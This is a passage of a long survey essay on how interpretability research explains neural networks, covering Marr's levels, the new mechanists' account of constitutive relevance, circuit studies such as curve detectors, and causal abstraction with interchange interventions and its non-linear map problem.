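In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2024), Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick found that the algorithm for the name task, which others had found in the smallest GPT-2, also appears in a larger one. About 78% of the heads involved also took part in a task that looks quite different, in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and has to say what colour one of them is. The researchers raised the larger model's accuracy on the coloured-objects task from 49.6%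 to 93.7% by adjusting four heads in the middle layers to act more as they do in the name task.

This is about the best evidence there is that an account in terms of operations is useful, since the researchers used it to identify what was going wrong and their repair worked. But to make the repair, they also had to know which parts of the network to adjust, in this case four heads.

### Which methods belong to which level

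If explanations at different levels answer different questions, it helps to know which questions each method can help answer. Ku and colleagues sorted methods for studying language models by Marr's levels. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) does the same for neural networks in general, using neuroscience as a guide.

| Level | Ku and colleagues | He and colleagues |
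|---|---|---|
| Computational | Reasoning from the training task; comparing answers with an ideal standard, such as the rules of probability | Observing typical behaviour; tightly controlled tests; models of ideal inference |
| Algorithmic | Patterns of error; judgements of similarity; word associations | Reverse-engineering the algorithm; sparse autoencoders; tracking representations |
| Implementation | Patching; sparse autoencoders; circuits such as induction heads | Locating the neurons, layers and circuits that carry out the algorithm |

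The middle row for Ku and colleagues contains only methods that do not look inside the network. They describe models of images and text that easily find an object with one distinctive feature, but when the models have to find a combination of features, they do worse as the number of objects grows. The models also mix features up, much as someone who has seen a red square and a blue circle may remember a red circle. People make the same mistakes when they have to take in many objects at once. Ku and colleagues infer that the models process the objects in parallel, using representations that share features. This claim about representations and steps predicts which scenes will cause errors without referring to any component of the network.

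The two groups disagree about sparse autoencoders, which are small extra networks that split activations into features a person can interpret. He and colleagues place them at the algorithmic level, and Ku and colleagues at the implementation level. Induction heads are also hard to place. Ku and colleagues list them under implementation, which is right for two particular heads in a particular model. But "find the last time this token occurred and copy what came next" is an algorithm, and the RASP program expresses it without reference to any model.

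I think this is because levels belong to claims, not tools. He and colleagues come close to saying so when they ask researchers to state the level of each claim. In their example, the claim that a model can complete sentences grammatically is computational. The claim that the model finds the subject, determines whether it is singular or plural, and picks the verb to match is algorithmic. The claim that certain neurons encode the subject's number is about implementation. A single experiment could produce all three. He and colleagues also think the field has concentrated on claims about implementation and neglected the computational level, so that people look for circuits behind behaviours, such as deception, that nobody has characterised very well.

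### What would count against this view

Suppose two networks fit the same list of operations, and a researcher makes the corresponding change to both, for example by erasing the record of the previous token. If only one network fails, the list has left out something that matters. One such case would only mean that the list needs work. If such cases kept appearing however carefully people wrote the lists, it would be hard to maintain that the parts don't matter.

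The list of primitives should also stay small. If every new task needs new entries, the list only catalogs what a model can do. To test this, researchers can take the primitives found in a few tasks, predict which of them a new task will use and what errors suppressing each one should cause, and then check the predictions. Lippl and colleagues made a start when they found that vectors from competition mathematics changed how Phi-4 planned routes, but they did not have a fixed list from which to make predictions about a new task.

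A list of operations also tends to explain a system's errors less well than its correct answers. An eight-digit calculator gets a nine-digit sum wrong because of the size of its display and memory, and you couldn't predict that from the rule for carrying. If the mistakes of language models come mostly from the way their parts store information and crowd it together, predicting those mistakes will require studying the parts.

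The film director example worries me most. The model usually got from the film to the year with no sign of the director as a step in between. If language models mostly work this way, tying inputs to outputs by associations learned one at a time, there will be few operations to list, and the explanation will have to describe what the weights store.

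## Explaining by parts within parts: the mechanists

A researcher who finds that a model skips a step has to look at what its parts are doing. The *new mechanists*, philosophers who mostly write about biology and neuroscience, think that, more generally, explaining how a system does something means saying which of its parts are involved, what each does, and how their organisation produces the result.

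William Bechtel and Robert Richardson's *Discovering Complexity* (1993) describes how scientists find mechanisms by *decomposing* what a system does into simpler functions and *localising* each function in a part. In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver defined a mechanism by its entities, which are its parts, and its activities, which are what the parts do to bring about change from a set-up condition to an end state. Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) added an account of levels and a test for which parts belong to a mechanism.

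### From a worm to its ions

*C. elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long, backs up when something touches its head. In 2021 Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, used it as their example, since neuroscientists know all of the worm's neurons and how they connect. The explanation runs through several levels:

1. *The worm.* A tap on the head leads to backward movement. This is the phenomenon to explain.
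2. *Neurons and muscles.* Two touch-sensitive neurons, ALML and ALMR, turn the tap into an electrical signal. Other neurons pass the signal on to motor neurons, which make the muscles contract.
3. *Channels, receptors and ions.* Inside a neuron, channels in the membrane open and let charged particles such as sodium ions through. Where two neurons meet, one releases a chemical such as glutamate, and receptors on the other respond to it.

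A biochemist could go on to explain a single channel by its moving parts. Machamer, Darden and Craver thought that explanations stop at whatever parts scientists in a given field treat as unproblematic.

"Higher" and "lower" have meaning only within one such hierarchy. A sodium ion that helps carry the signal is two levels below the worm's reversal, while a sodium ion in the soil, though the same size, isn't at any level of this mechanism. Each mechanism is also for something the worm does, such as backing up or feeding, rather than for the worm as a whole, and a neuron may belong to one mechanism and not another. Likewise, a mechanist would look for the mechanism by which GPT-2 completes a certain kind of sentence, not for "the mechanism of GPT-2".

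### Which parts belong to the mechanism

The worm has many parts that play no role in backing up. Craver's name for the relation between a mechanism and the parts that do matter is *constitutive relevance*, and his test for it is *mutual manipulability*. Let S be the whole and ψ what it does, and let X be a part and φ what that part does. X's φ-ing is relevant to S's ψ-ing if, in the circumstances we want to explain:

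1. X is a part of S;
2. some change to X's φ-ing changes S's ψ-ing; and
3. some change to S's ψ-ing changes X's φ-ing.

ALML is part of the worm. To check the second condition, an experimenter could silence ALML and see whether a tap still makes the worm back up. To check the third, the experimenter could tap the worm and record from ALML.

The cash register shows why Craver requires influence in both directions. Cutting the power cable stops the register from adding, but making the register add does not change the cable's voltage. Making the register add warms the casing slightly, but warming the casing does not change the total. The cable meets only the second condition and the casing only the third, so neither passes the test.

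Interpretability researchers already run both halves of this test. For one half, they ablate or patch a component and check whether the behaviour changes. For the other, they give the network inputs that do and do not call for the behaviour, and compare the component's activations. A component that passes only the first half could be like the power cable, and one that passes only the second could be like the warm casing.

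### Can anyone change the whole separately from its parts?

Craver took his notion of a change from James Woodward's theory of causation. In that theory, an *ideal intervention* on one thing, made to test whether it influences another, must not affect the second except through the first. For example, to find out whether a barometer's needle causes storms, we should move the needle by hand. Lowering the air pressure would also move the needle, but it could cause a storm on its own.

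In 2016 Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argued that the third condition cannot meet this standard. Their example is the Mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. Certain cells release potassium ions and lose pressure, and the tissue around them collapses. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The folding cannot change unless at least one of the activities that make it up changes.
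2. So anything that changes the folding also changes some of those activities.
3. The folding does not cause these changes in the parts, because they are part of the folding. The intervention reaches the whole and the parts together, as lowering the air pressure reaches both the needle and the weather.
4. So nobody can ideally intervene on the whole to test its influence on its parts.

If Craver keeps Woodward's standard, nothing meets the third condition, so the test cannot identify any components. If he relaxes the standard so that touching the plant meets it, the theory implies that the folding causes the potassium release. Most mechanists reject that conclusion because they hold that a cause must be distinct from its effect and come before it.

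Baumgartner and Gebharter then tried to repair the test. They call an intervention *fat-handed* if it changes several things at once. If experimenters can change the whole by changing the part, and vice versa, but every intervention on the whole is fat-handed, Baumgartner and Gebharter think the best explanation is that the part helps to constitute the whole. Şerban and Holm's *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments* describes a later version, in which constitution explains why nobody can break the link between a mechanism and its components.

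Craver, Glennan and Povich replied that Craver had meant the test as an account of evidence, and that critics had mistaken it for an account of what constitution is. They also redescribed the experiments, treating the mechanism as a chain of events between the tap and the backward movement. In the experiment that seemed to intervene on the whole, the experimenter taps the worm and records from a neuron further along the chain. In the other, the experimenter stimulates or silences the neuron and watches the movement. Both experiments change an earlier event and observe a later, separate one, so Woodward's theory applies to them. The two must also test the same activity of the neuron. On this account, the neuron is a component because its activity lies causally between the tap and the movement.

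In 2025, Baumgartner and Casini denied in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* that the new version keeps the spirit of the old test while avoiding its confusion. But the reply gives interpretability researchers a usable procedure, since a network has a clear input and output.

Mechanists also have to decide which parts of a transformer are relevant to an explanation. Almost every active neuron adds something to the residual stream, and almost anything in the stream can shift the final scores a little, so nearly the whole network lies causally between "The capital of France is" and "Paris". In a passage that Baumgartner and Casini quote, Craver says that a good explanation describes "all and only" the relevant components. Lying causally between input and output isn't enough to identify those components in a transformer, so someone has to decide how large an effect must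 be to count.

### Functional analysis as an unfinished mechanism

Fodor and Cummins thought that a psychologist could explain a capacity without knowing about the parts. *The cognitive neuroscience revolution* (Boone and Piccinini, 2015) traces much of this attitude to the digital computer. One machine runs many programs, and we can explain what it is doing by describing the program. If the mind is a program, it could run on something other than a brain. Putnam wrote in 1975, "We could be made of Swiss cheese and it wouldn't matter." Psychologists could then study the program and leave the brain to neuroscientists.

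Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver answered in 2011 that a functional analysis is a *mechanism sketch*, an explanation of a mechanism that leaves out some of its structure. Suppose someone says that a device multiplies 37 by 48 by multiplying by one digit at a time and adding the results. Other methods would also give 1776, so the explanation is correct only if the device uses this one. If it does, some part of it must multiply by single digits and some part, possibly the same one, must add. The analysis therefore makes a claim about the device's parts without identifying them, and evidence about those parts can show it to be wrong.

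The film example supports the mechanists. The models' correct answers fitted the analysis "find the director, then find the director's year of birth", and Khandelwal and Pavlick had reason to doubt it only once they looked inside the models.

Kaplan stated a stricter rule, also in 2011, called the *model-to-mechanism mapping* requirement. A model explains a phenomenon to the extent that its variables correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between its variables correspond to causal relations between those parts. A model that predicts well but has no such mapping only describes the phenomenon. For normalisation, the rule requires something in the circuit to correspond to the sum in the denominator.

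Kaplan also wrote that, other things being equal, a more accurate and detailed model explains better. Critics took this to mean that mechanists object to leaving anything out. Boone and Piccinini think such an objection would be a mistake. They distinguish a sketch, which omits details nobody knows yet, from a schema, which omits details on purpose. Their example is Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 model, which explains the voltage spike in a firing neuron by changes in how easily ions cross its membrane. Hodgkin and Huxley did not know how those changes came about, so their model was a sketch. It became a schema after others discovered how ion channels work, because scientists then left the channels out on purpose so that the model would cover more cases.

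Boone and Piccinini fit Marr's upper two levels into the same scheme by treating a description of what a system computes, or of the steps it uses, as a sketch or schema of its mechanism. They think much of Marr's work showed how vision could be done, and that neuroscientists can now ask how brains do it.

Boone and Piccinini replace the old division of labour with a hierarchy in which every level has both structure and function. In the visual cortex, for example, single cells respond to lines at particular orientations. Groups of these cells form columns that help to detect edges, and the columns make up an area that computes the boundaries of objects. Each level implements the one above it. Here they disagree with Craver, who distinguishes how a system realises one of its properties from how it is built out of parts. Craver thinks we can ask all three of Marr's questions about the visual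 area and then ask them again about a column, whereas Boone and Piccinini think that describing the columns already explains how the area is implemented.

They also argue that functions and structures limit each other, so researchers in each science must take account of the other. A plastic carburettor can work in a lawn mower but will fail in a Ford truck. A neuron needs time to recover after firing, so it can't fire more than about 1,000 times a second, which limits the codes a brain can use. The induction heads described earlier are similar, because copying what followed the last "Ana" takes two attention layers in sequence. A one-layer model can't use that algorithm, so a functional analysis that attributes it to such a model must be wrong.

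Mechanists who accept schemata disagree less with people who explain by operations, because both can leave out the details of a circuit. The mechanists still insist that an explanation by operations makes a testable claim about a particular system's parts. This seems right for the question of how a given network reaches an answer. It is less convincing for Chirimuuta's question of why unrelated circuits normalise, because the answer appeals to the statistics of natural images, which are not a component of any of those circuits.

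### Taking a network apart

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms. Many methods explain single decisions, for example by highlighting the part of an image that mattered most. Kästner and Crook think this is not enough to predict failures. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Highlighting the label would show that it mattered, but not why. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to a thing and to its written name, which explains the error and lets researchers predict others like it.

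Their main case is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on curve detectors in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images:

1. *Decomposition.* For each neuron in the first five layers of a certain type, the team generated an image that activated it strongly. They labelled the neurons and sorted them into families, such as those for lines, curves and contrasts of colour.
2. *Localisation.* Starting from the neurons that seemed to detect curves, they followed the weights back towards the input. Filters for simple striped patterns feed neurons for rough lines, which feed neurons for lines and early curves, which in turn feed the curve detectors.
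3. *Ruling out a rival.* The neurons might have been detecting a few particular curved objects. The team showed them artificial curves with different colours and fillings, and they responded anyway.
4. *Recomposition.* One researcher set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the proposed algorithm. Given the same images, the artificial curve detectors responded much as the trained ones did.

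The circuit has more than 50,000 parameters, but Olah's team could describe its algorithm in a few sentences. Kästner and Crook regard the last step, building a copy by hand, as a severe test, one that a false account would probably have failed. The copy shows that the proposed steps are enough to detect curves. But different algorithms can produce the same responses, so evidence that InceptionV1 uses those steps must also come from its own weights.

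In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2024; published as a book chapter in 2026) organises such work around the same three strategies of decomposition, localisation and recomposition. Rabiza also asks whether a neural network is a mechanism. A strict mechanist requires physical parts, but a network usually runs as a series of matrix multiplications on a general-purpose chip, and no part of the chip is a particular neuron. Rabiza therefore treats the description of the network as a mechanism sketch, a description of what any hardware must be able to do to run the network. The missing physical details matter only occasionally, such as when a phone is too slow for the model.

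That answer fits the way interpretability researchers work, but Rabiza's account of the hierarchy is less persuasive. He treats simple features as lower-level parts that make up complex ones. By Craver's definition, a line detector in an early layer helps cause the curve detector's activity but is not a component of the curve detector. Both detectors are components of the curve circuit, which is a component of whatever classifies the image. Weights are parts of neurons, neurons are parts of circuits, and circuits, which can span many layers, are parts of the network.

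A more basic worry is that networks might not divide into components with separate functions. Kästner and Crook reply that this is a matter of degree, and that the components need not be neurons or layers. They add that nobody has to examine all 175 billion parameters of GPT-3 one at a time, because patterns recur. In InceptionV1, for instance, many neurons detect the same shape at different angles. But the designers of image networks chose an architecture that suits the way large shapes consist of smaller ones, so curve detectors are a favourable case, and we can't infer from them how well a language model will decompose.

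### What a complete explanation would include

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, complain that many interpretability studies stop at localisation, where researchers find a component that affects a behaviour but don't explain what the component does. Words such as "encode" and "represent" can make this gap hard to notice, because they name an activity but not how it happens.

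They propose describing a capacity at four levels, based on the scheme that Marr published with Tomaso Poggio in 1976. Their example is the recall of facts:

| Level | What it says about recalling a fact |
|---|---|
| Computational | Given a subject and a relation (France, capital), return the attribute that completes a true fact (Paris) |
| Algorithmic | Raise the scores of attributes that go with the subject, with the relation, and with the two together; combine the scores; choose the highest |
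| Primitive operations | Look something up: a key detects a pattern, and its paired value supplies associated information |
| Implementation | The feed-forward or attention layers that carry out the lookups |

To illustrate the algorithm, suppose "France" adds 4 points to "French", 3 to "Paris" and 2 to "euro", while "capital" adds 3 each to "Paris", "Rome" and "Madrid". "Paris" has the highest total, 6 points, even before the model adds anything for the combination of "France" and "capital".

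Researchers can use each level to decide what to look for at the others. If feed-forward layers perform the lookups, some rows of the first weight matrix should respond to the subject, and the matching columns of the second should raise the scores of its attributes. Vilas and colleagues want researchers to check that the same prediction fails in an untrained network. Without this check, researchers might infer a mechanism where there is none.

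Vilas and colleagues are also sceptical of starting with the smallest parts and working upwards. Neuroscientists who set out to map all the connections in a brain hoped that doing so would help explain mental abilities, but Vilas and colleagues think the results have fallen well short. Researchers who claim to start without a theory still choose which parts to study and which behaviours to measure.

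### Five questions about one neuron

Hu and colleagues separate the inferences a researcher must make to get from noticing an interesting component to describing a mechanism. For example, a language model continuing "The keys to the cabinet" should write "are", because the subject is plural, even though the nearest noun is singular. A researcher might find a feed-forward neuron that is active at "keys", and find that ablating it makes the model more likely to write "is".

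*Is the neuron the right thing to study?* The researcher may have found a neuron because they were examining neurons. In the prefrontal cortex, scientists can still decode features of a task from a population of cells after excluding the cells that respond selectively to those features. The researcher could similarly train a probe on the rest of the layer. If the probe can still detect that the subject is plural, the information isn't confined to this neuron. The neuron could still be important. David Bau and colleagues found single units in image networks that had clear meanings and changed the output when manipulated. But other work suggests that a unit's selectivity can be a poor guide to how much the task depends on that unit.

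To test whether the network uses the information, the researcher can set the neuron's activation at "keys" to the value it has at "cabinet", without changing anything else at that point. If "is" becomes more likely relative to "are", later layers are using something the neuron carries.

*What role does it play?* Two explanations fit everything so far. The neuron could record that the subject is plural. Or it could mark "keys" as the subject, so that when it is missing, the model mistakes "cabinet" for the subject and chooses a singular verb. Hu and colleagues recommend deriving different predictions from the rival roles:

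| Test | If it records a plural subject | If it marks the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate it in "The key to the cabinets" | Little change, since it was inactive | "are" gains, since "cabinets" now looks like the subject |
| Switch it on at "key" in "The key to the cabinet" | "are" gains | Little change, since it was already on |
| Ablate it in "The keys to the cabinets" | "is" gains | Little change, since both nouns are plural |

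The effect of ablating a neuron can still understate its contribution. Suppose the score for "are" is 5 points above the score for "is", and the neuron is responsible for 2 of those points. Ablating it should reduce the lead to 3. But later components may partly make up for the loss, as Rushing and Nanda found with ablated attention heads. If a later head added 1.5 points, the lead would only fall to 4.5, and the neuron's measured effect would be 0.5 points instead of 2. The researcher could check for this by repeating the ablation while holding the later components at their original activations.

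*How are the roles organised?* Compensation of this kind is evidence about how components depend on each other. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, cells in both halves of a motor area showed activity that predicted the movement. One half might have maintained this activity alone, each might have kept its own copy, or each might have needed the other. When the experimenters briefly silenced one half, the activity was disturbed but soon recovered. When they silenced both, it had not recovered by the end of the wait. The results suggest that either half can maintain the plan for the movement and restore it in the other. A researcher could likewise ablate the neuron and the later head separately, and then together. If the separate ablations have small effects and the joint one has a large effect, the two components probably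 back each other up.

*What stays the same in other networks?* If the researcher retrains the model from a different random starting point, the new model may have no neuron for plural subjects. If it still records number at the subject and uses attention to carry it to the verb, the neuron was a detail of the first model. Similarly, sparse autoencoders trained independently can differ in their individual features, while the set of directions that the features cover together is reproducible. The researcher then has to go back to the question of what to study, perhaps with a group of neurons as the new candidate. Mechanists can accept this, because the parts of a mechanism don't have to be single neurons, but someone still has to find the group and show what it does.

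## Explaining by matching interventions across levels: causal abstraction

*Causal abstraction* offers an exact standard for showing what a group of neurons does. By this standard, a simple algorithm explains a network when changing a variable in the algorithm has an effect that matches the effect of the corresponding change inside the network.

The view rests on Woodward's (2003) account of causal explanation, in which explaining an event means identifying what made a difference to it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) treats computational explanation as a special case, in which the variables of an algorithm make the difference. For example, if a cash register adds 37 and 48 by carrying, erasing the carried 1 should change the total from 85 to 75.

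Interventions matter because a mere correspondence between states is too easy to find. Early accounts held that a physical system runs a program if its states can be paired with the program's states in the right order. Putnam and John Searle objected that almost anything would then run almost any program. For example, we could label the successive states of a rock as the successive states of a cash register. David Chalmers answered in the 1990s that the system must also divide into parts whose causal relations match those in the program. Causal abstraction makes this requirement precise.

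### Adding three numbers

Suppose a network takes three numbers, A, B and C, and always outputs their sum. One hypothesis is that it first computes A + B, stores the result, and then adds C. Another is that it first computes B + C and then adds A. Both hypotheses predict the same output for every input, so we can't distinguish them by looking at outputs alone.

An *interchange intervention*, which sets a variable to the value it would have had on a different input, can distinguish the two algorithms. The original input is called the *base*, and the input that supplies the new value is called the *source*. Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 9). In the first algorithm, the stored sum is 3 for the base and 9 for the source, so replacing the 3 with the 9 gives 9 + 3 = 12. In the second algorithm, the stored sum is 14 for the source, so the same intervention gives 1 + 14 =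 15.

The experimenter then does the same to the network by patching activations from the source run into the base run at the place where the sum is supposed to be. The algorithm's output gives an exact prediction of the network's output, which ordinary patching lacks.

One pair of inputs is rarely enough, and this pair is worse than it looks. A place that holds only C would also give 12, since 1 + 2 + 9 = 12. Changing the source to (4, 7, 9) separates all the candidates:

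| What the patched place holds | Answer with source (4, 5, 9) | Answer with source (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| A + B | 12 | 14 |
| B + C | 15 | 17 |
| A + C | 15 | 15 |
| C alone | 12 | 12 |
| The final total | 18 | 20 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of pairs for which the patched network gives the answer that the patched algorithm gives:

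$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs where network and algorithm agree after the intervention}}{\text{all pairs tested}}$$

If the patched network and the algorithm agree on 190 pairs out of 200, the accuracy is 95%. Whether a score is good depends on the task. When the answer can only be yes or no, even a useless patch will agree with the algorithm about half the time.

### The condition in general

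The definition needs two causal models, each of which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each variable from others. The high-level model $H$ is the algorithm. The low-level model $L$ is the network, with a variable for every neuron. A map $\tau$ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a second map $\omega$ translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

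$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

where $L_i$ is the network after intervention $i$, and "Run" gives the values of all the variables once the computation has finished. On the left, the experimenter intervenes on the network, lets it run, and translates the result. On the right, they translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. In the adding example, both routes should arrive at a stored sum of 9 and an answer of 12.

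Paul Rubenstein and colleagues proposed this condition in 2017. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, it guarantees that the two models agree, but not that any particular part of the network represents a given variable. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern added this second guarantee in 2019 with *constructive abstraction*, in which each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons. The groups can't overlap, and some neurons may belong to none. Atticus Geiger and colleagues generalised the theory in *Causal Abstraction: A Theoretical Foundation for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which also covers cases where the network's variables have to be redescribed before they can be grouped.

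Geiger and colleagues illustrate constructive abstraction with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes for a pair of diamonds and a pair of smiling faces, because both pairs match. It is also yes for a diamond with a square and a star with a circle, because neither pair matches. An obvious algorithm checks each pair for a match and then compares the two results.

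A small network can do this with four inputs, each 0 or 1. Two neurons in its first hidden layer compare the first pair. One is active if the first input is larger, the other if the second is larger, and neither if they are equal. Two more neurons compare the second pair. Let $a$ be 1 if the first pair differs and 0 if it matches, and let $b$ be the same for the second pair. The rest of the network computes

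$$y = \max(0,\ |a - b| - 0.99\,(a + b))$$

and a $y$ of zero means "yes". (The 0.99 terms must be subtracted, or two pairs that both differ would get a "no".)

Suppose the first pair matches in the base and the second differs. Then $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, so $y$ is 0.01 and the answer is "no". If the first two hidden neurons instead take their values from a source whose first pair differs, then $a = 1$, so $y$ is 0 and the answer becomes "yes". The algorithm also answers "yes", because changing "the first pair matches" to "the first pair differs" makes both pairs differ. Each check corresponds to two neurons, and the four neurons of the second hidden layer have no counterpart in the algorithm. Leaving those four out is legitimate here because the algorithm still predicts the effect of every one of its interventions.

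### Finding a direction to patch

That network is tidy because someone chose its weights by hand. Training usually spreads a quantity over many neurons that also carry other information. When Geiger and other colleagues trained a network on the same task, they found no groups of neurons that matched the algorithm. They found a match after rotating the activation space, which let a variable correspond to a direction spanning several neurons.

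To see how this works, suppose two neurons of the adding network hold a mixture of S, which is A + B, and C. The first neuron's activation is 0.8S − 0.6C and the second's is 0.6S + 0.8C. For the base (1, 2, 3) the activations are (0.6, 4.2), and for the source (4, 7, 9) they are (3.4, 13.8). Patching the first neuron changes the answer to 6.56 and patching the second changes it to 19.44, while the algorithm predicts 14. The sum lies along the direction $v = (0.8, 0.6)$, so the experimenter should replace only that component:

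$$h' = h_{base} + \big(v \cdot h_{source} - v \cdot h_{base}\big)\, v$$

The bracket is 11 − 3 = 8, the change in A + B. Adding $8v$ to the base activations gives (7, 9). The later layers decode these activations into a stored sum of 11 and an unchanged C of 3, and output 14.

In a real network nobody knows $v$ in advance. *Distributed alignment search*, a method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, finds it by training:

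1. The researcher chooses an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer of the network, and how many directions the variable may occupy.
2. The search starts from an arbitrary rotation of that layer's activations.
3. For many pairs of inputs, a program rotates the base and source activations, copies the chosen coordinates from source to base, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network.
4. It compares the network's answer with the algorithm's prediction and adjusts the rotation to reduce the error. The network's own weights stay fixed.
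5. The researcher measures the interchange intervention accuracy on pairs that the search has not used.

Distributed alignment search looks for a direction that has the right effects when someone changes it, so it comes much closer than a probe to providing what an explanation requires.

### Readable quantities that the output did not use

The difference matters in practice. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers on a task with an obvious algorithm. Given a number N, a base B and a position D, the model had to give the digit at position D when N is written in base B. The answer is

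$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

where the brackets mean rounding down and "mod" takes the remainder. For N = 437, B = 8 and D = 1, we divide 437 by 8 to get 54.625, round down to 54, and divide by 8 again, which leaves 6. This is correct, since 437 is 665 in base 8.

The researchers trained three ten-layer models from different random starting points, with N up to 999 and B from 2 to 30. The models averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of N and B held out of training. The researchers then used linear probes to look for the steps of the formula inside the models. At the token position of D, which comes after N and B in the input, a probe recovered $B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 1.00 and $N/B^D$ with 0.96. At the output, a probe recovered the final digit with 0.94. Predicting the same three quantities directly from N, B and D gave only 0.25, 0.50 and 0.33. So it looked as if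 the model computed the quotient at D's position and passed it to the output.

There was already reason for caution, because probes could read much of this from untrained networks. Training had greatly improved how well probes read $B^D$, but for the quotient it had closed at most about a third of the gap between the untrained network's score and a perfect one.

Darade and Thorat next blocked the output positions from attending to D's position. Doing this in every layer cut accuracy to 32%. Blocking only layers 2 to 9 left accuracy at 91%, but also blocking layer 1 reduced it to 35%. The output evidently depended most on something it read early. To find out what, the researchers left the route open but replaced everything the output read from D's position, in every layer, with what it would have read on another input, the donor. Each donor differed from the original input in one respect.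 The quotient depends on all three numbers, so if the route carried it, a donor with a different N should also change the answer.

| How the donor differed | Kept the original answer | Switched to the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| In N | 100% | 0% |
| In B | 100% | 0% |
| In D | 0% | 99.84% |

The route carried D and nothing else that affected the answer. A search for the connections that the models needed had a similar result. The models still answered 93.4% of questions correctly with only about a fifth of the possible attention connections, and N, B and D reached the output mostly by separate routes.

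Darade and Thorat limit their claim to these routes. They did not work out how the output positions combine the three numbers, and the models may well compute a quotient there. But the experiment rules out a particular claim about where the quotient comes from, which the probes had made very plausible. It also doesn't rely on a learned direction. Darade and Thorat replaced everything the output read from D's position, so they could not have missed a quotient by patching the wrong part.

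### Any network, any algorithm

A positive result from distributed alignment search depends much more on the map. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction says that the map has to be a rotation, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that restriction. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

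- The possible inputs can be counted off one by one, as all finite texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- Every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible answer.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

None of these is unreasonable. The team proved that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the second, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, because a language model's final matrix may make some tokens impossible to choose, but this seems rare in practice.

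The adding network illustrates the proof. Since no two inputs share activations, a layer's activations identify the input. A sufficiently complicated map can recode them as a list of numbers, each of which identifies the whole input. Patching then replaces one number in the code for (1, 2, 3) with one from the code for (4, 5, 9). The network never produces this mixed code in a normal run, so the map's designer can choose which activations it stands for. They can choose activations that make the network output 12 to support the first hypothesis, or 15 to support the second. The third condition guarantees that suitable activations exist. The network need not have computed either sum, because the designer has built the algorithm into the map.

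The theorem proves that certain maps exist, but not that anyone would find one by accident, so the team also trained maps of different kinds. One set of experiments used a three-layer network on the task with two pairs, with a ten-layer reversible network as the non-linear map. With rotations, accuracy for the expected algorithm fell considerably in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the layer no longer held the algorithm's variables in usable form. With the non-linear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps also exceeded 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

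The other set used Pythia models and the name task from the study by Tigges and colleagues, in which the model must supply the name that appears only once. The algorithm's single intermediate variable recorded the order of the names. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task, but non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model began to perform the task correctly after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map achieved nearly perfect accuracy at every stage, including before training. Rotations came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

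These experiments go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. They make it hard to treat a high score alone as evidence. If a map can match the name-order algorithm to a network with random weights, it would presumably match the algorithm to a trained model too, whatever that model was doing.

### Which maps to allow

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep their definition. If a map lets us control a network exactly as the algorithm predicts, they accept that the network implements the algorithm, however strange the map. But they deny that every such implementation is a good explanation. We usually want to know what a system will do with inputs nobody has tried. If a child judges pairs of shapes and faces by the algorithm described above, she should also be able to judge pairs of arrows once she can tell up from down. A map fitted only to shapes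 and faces gives us no reason to expect this.

They also say that such maps can be very hard to learn, and that even reversible networks with many layers failed to learn them. That failure occurred with only one of the three algorithms that Sutter and colleagues tried on the task with two pairs. In that algorithm, the network was supposed to copy the first object and compute the rest in one step, and accuracy stayed around 50%, which is chance. The non-linear maps for the other two algorithms were easy enough to learn, so the difficulty of learning gives little protection.

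Sutter and colleagues also tested whether a non-linear map would generalise, by training it on sentences with one set of names and testing it on sentences with another. Its accuracy was low, which suggests that the map had learned facts about particular names. A variable that recorded the order of any two names should have worked for new ones.

The usual restriction is to allow only rotations, or linear maps more generally. The best reason for this is that every attention head and feed-forward neuron starts by multiplying the residual stream by weights, so it can pick up a quantity that lies along a direction in a single step. A three-layer network cannot itself extract a quantity that only a ten-layer map can extract. On this reasoning, the map should compute no more than the next part of the network could. Linear maps are then a sensible default, though the limit could differ for other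 kinds of network.

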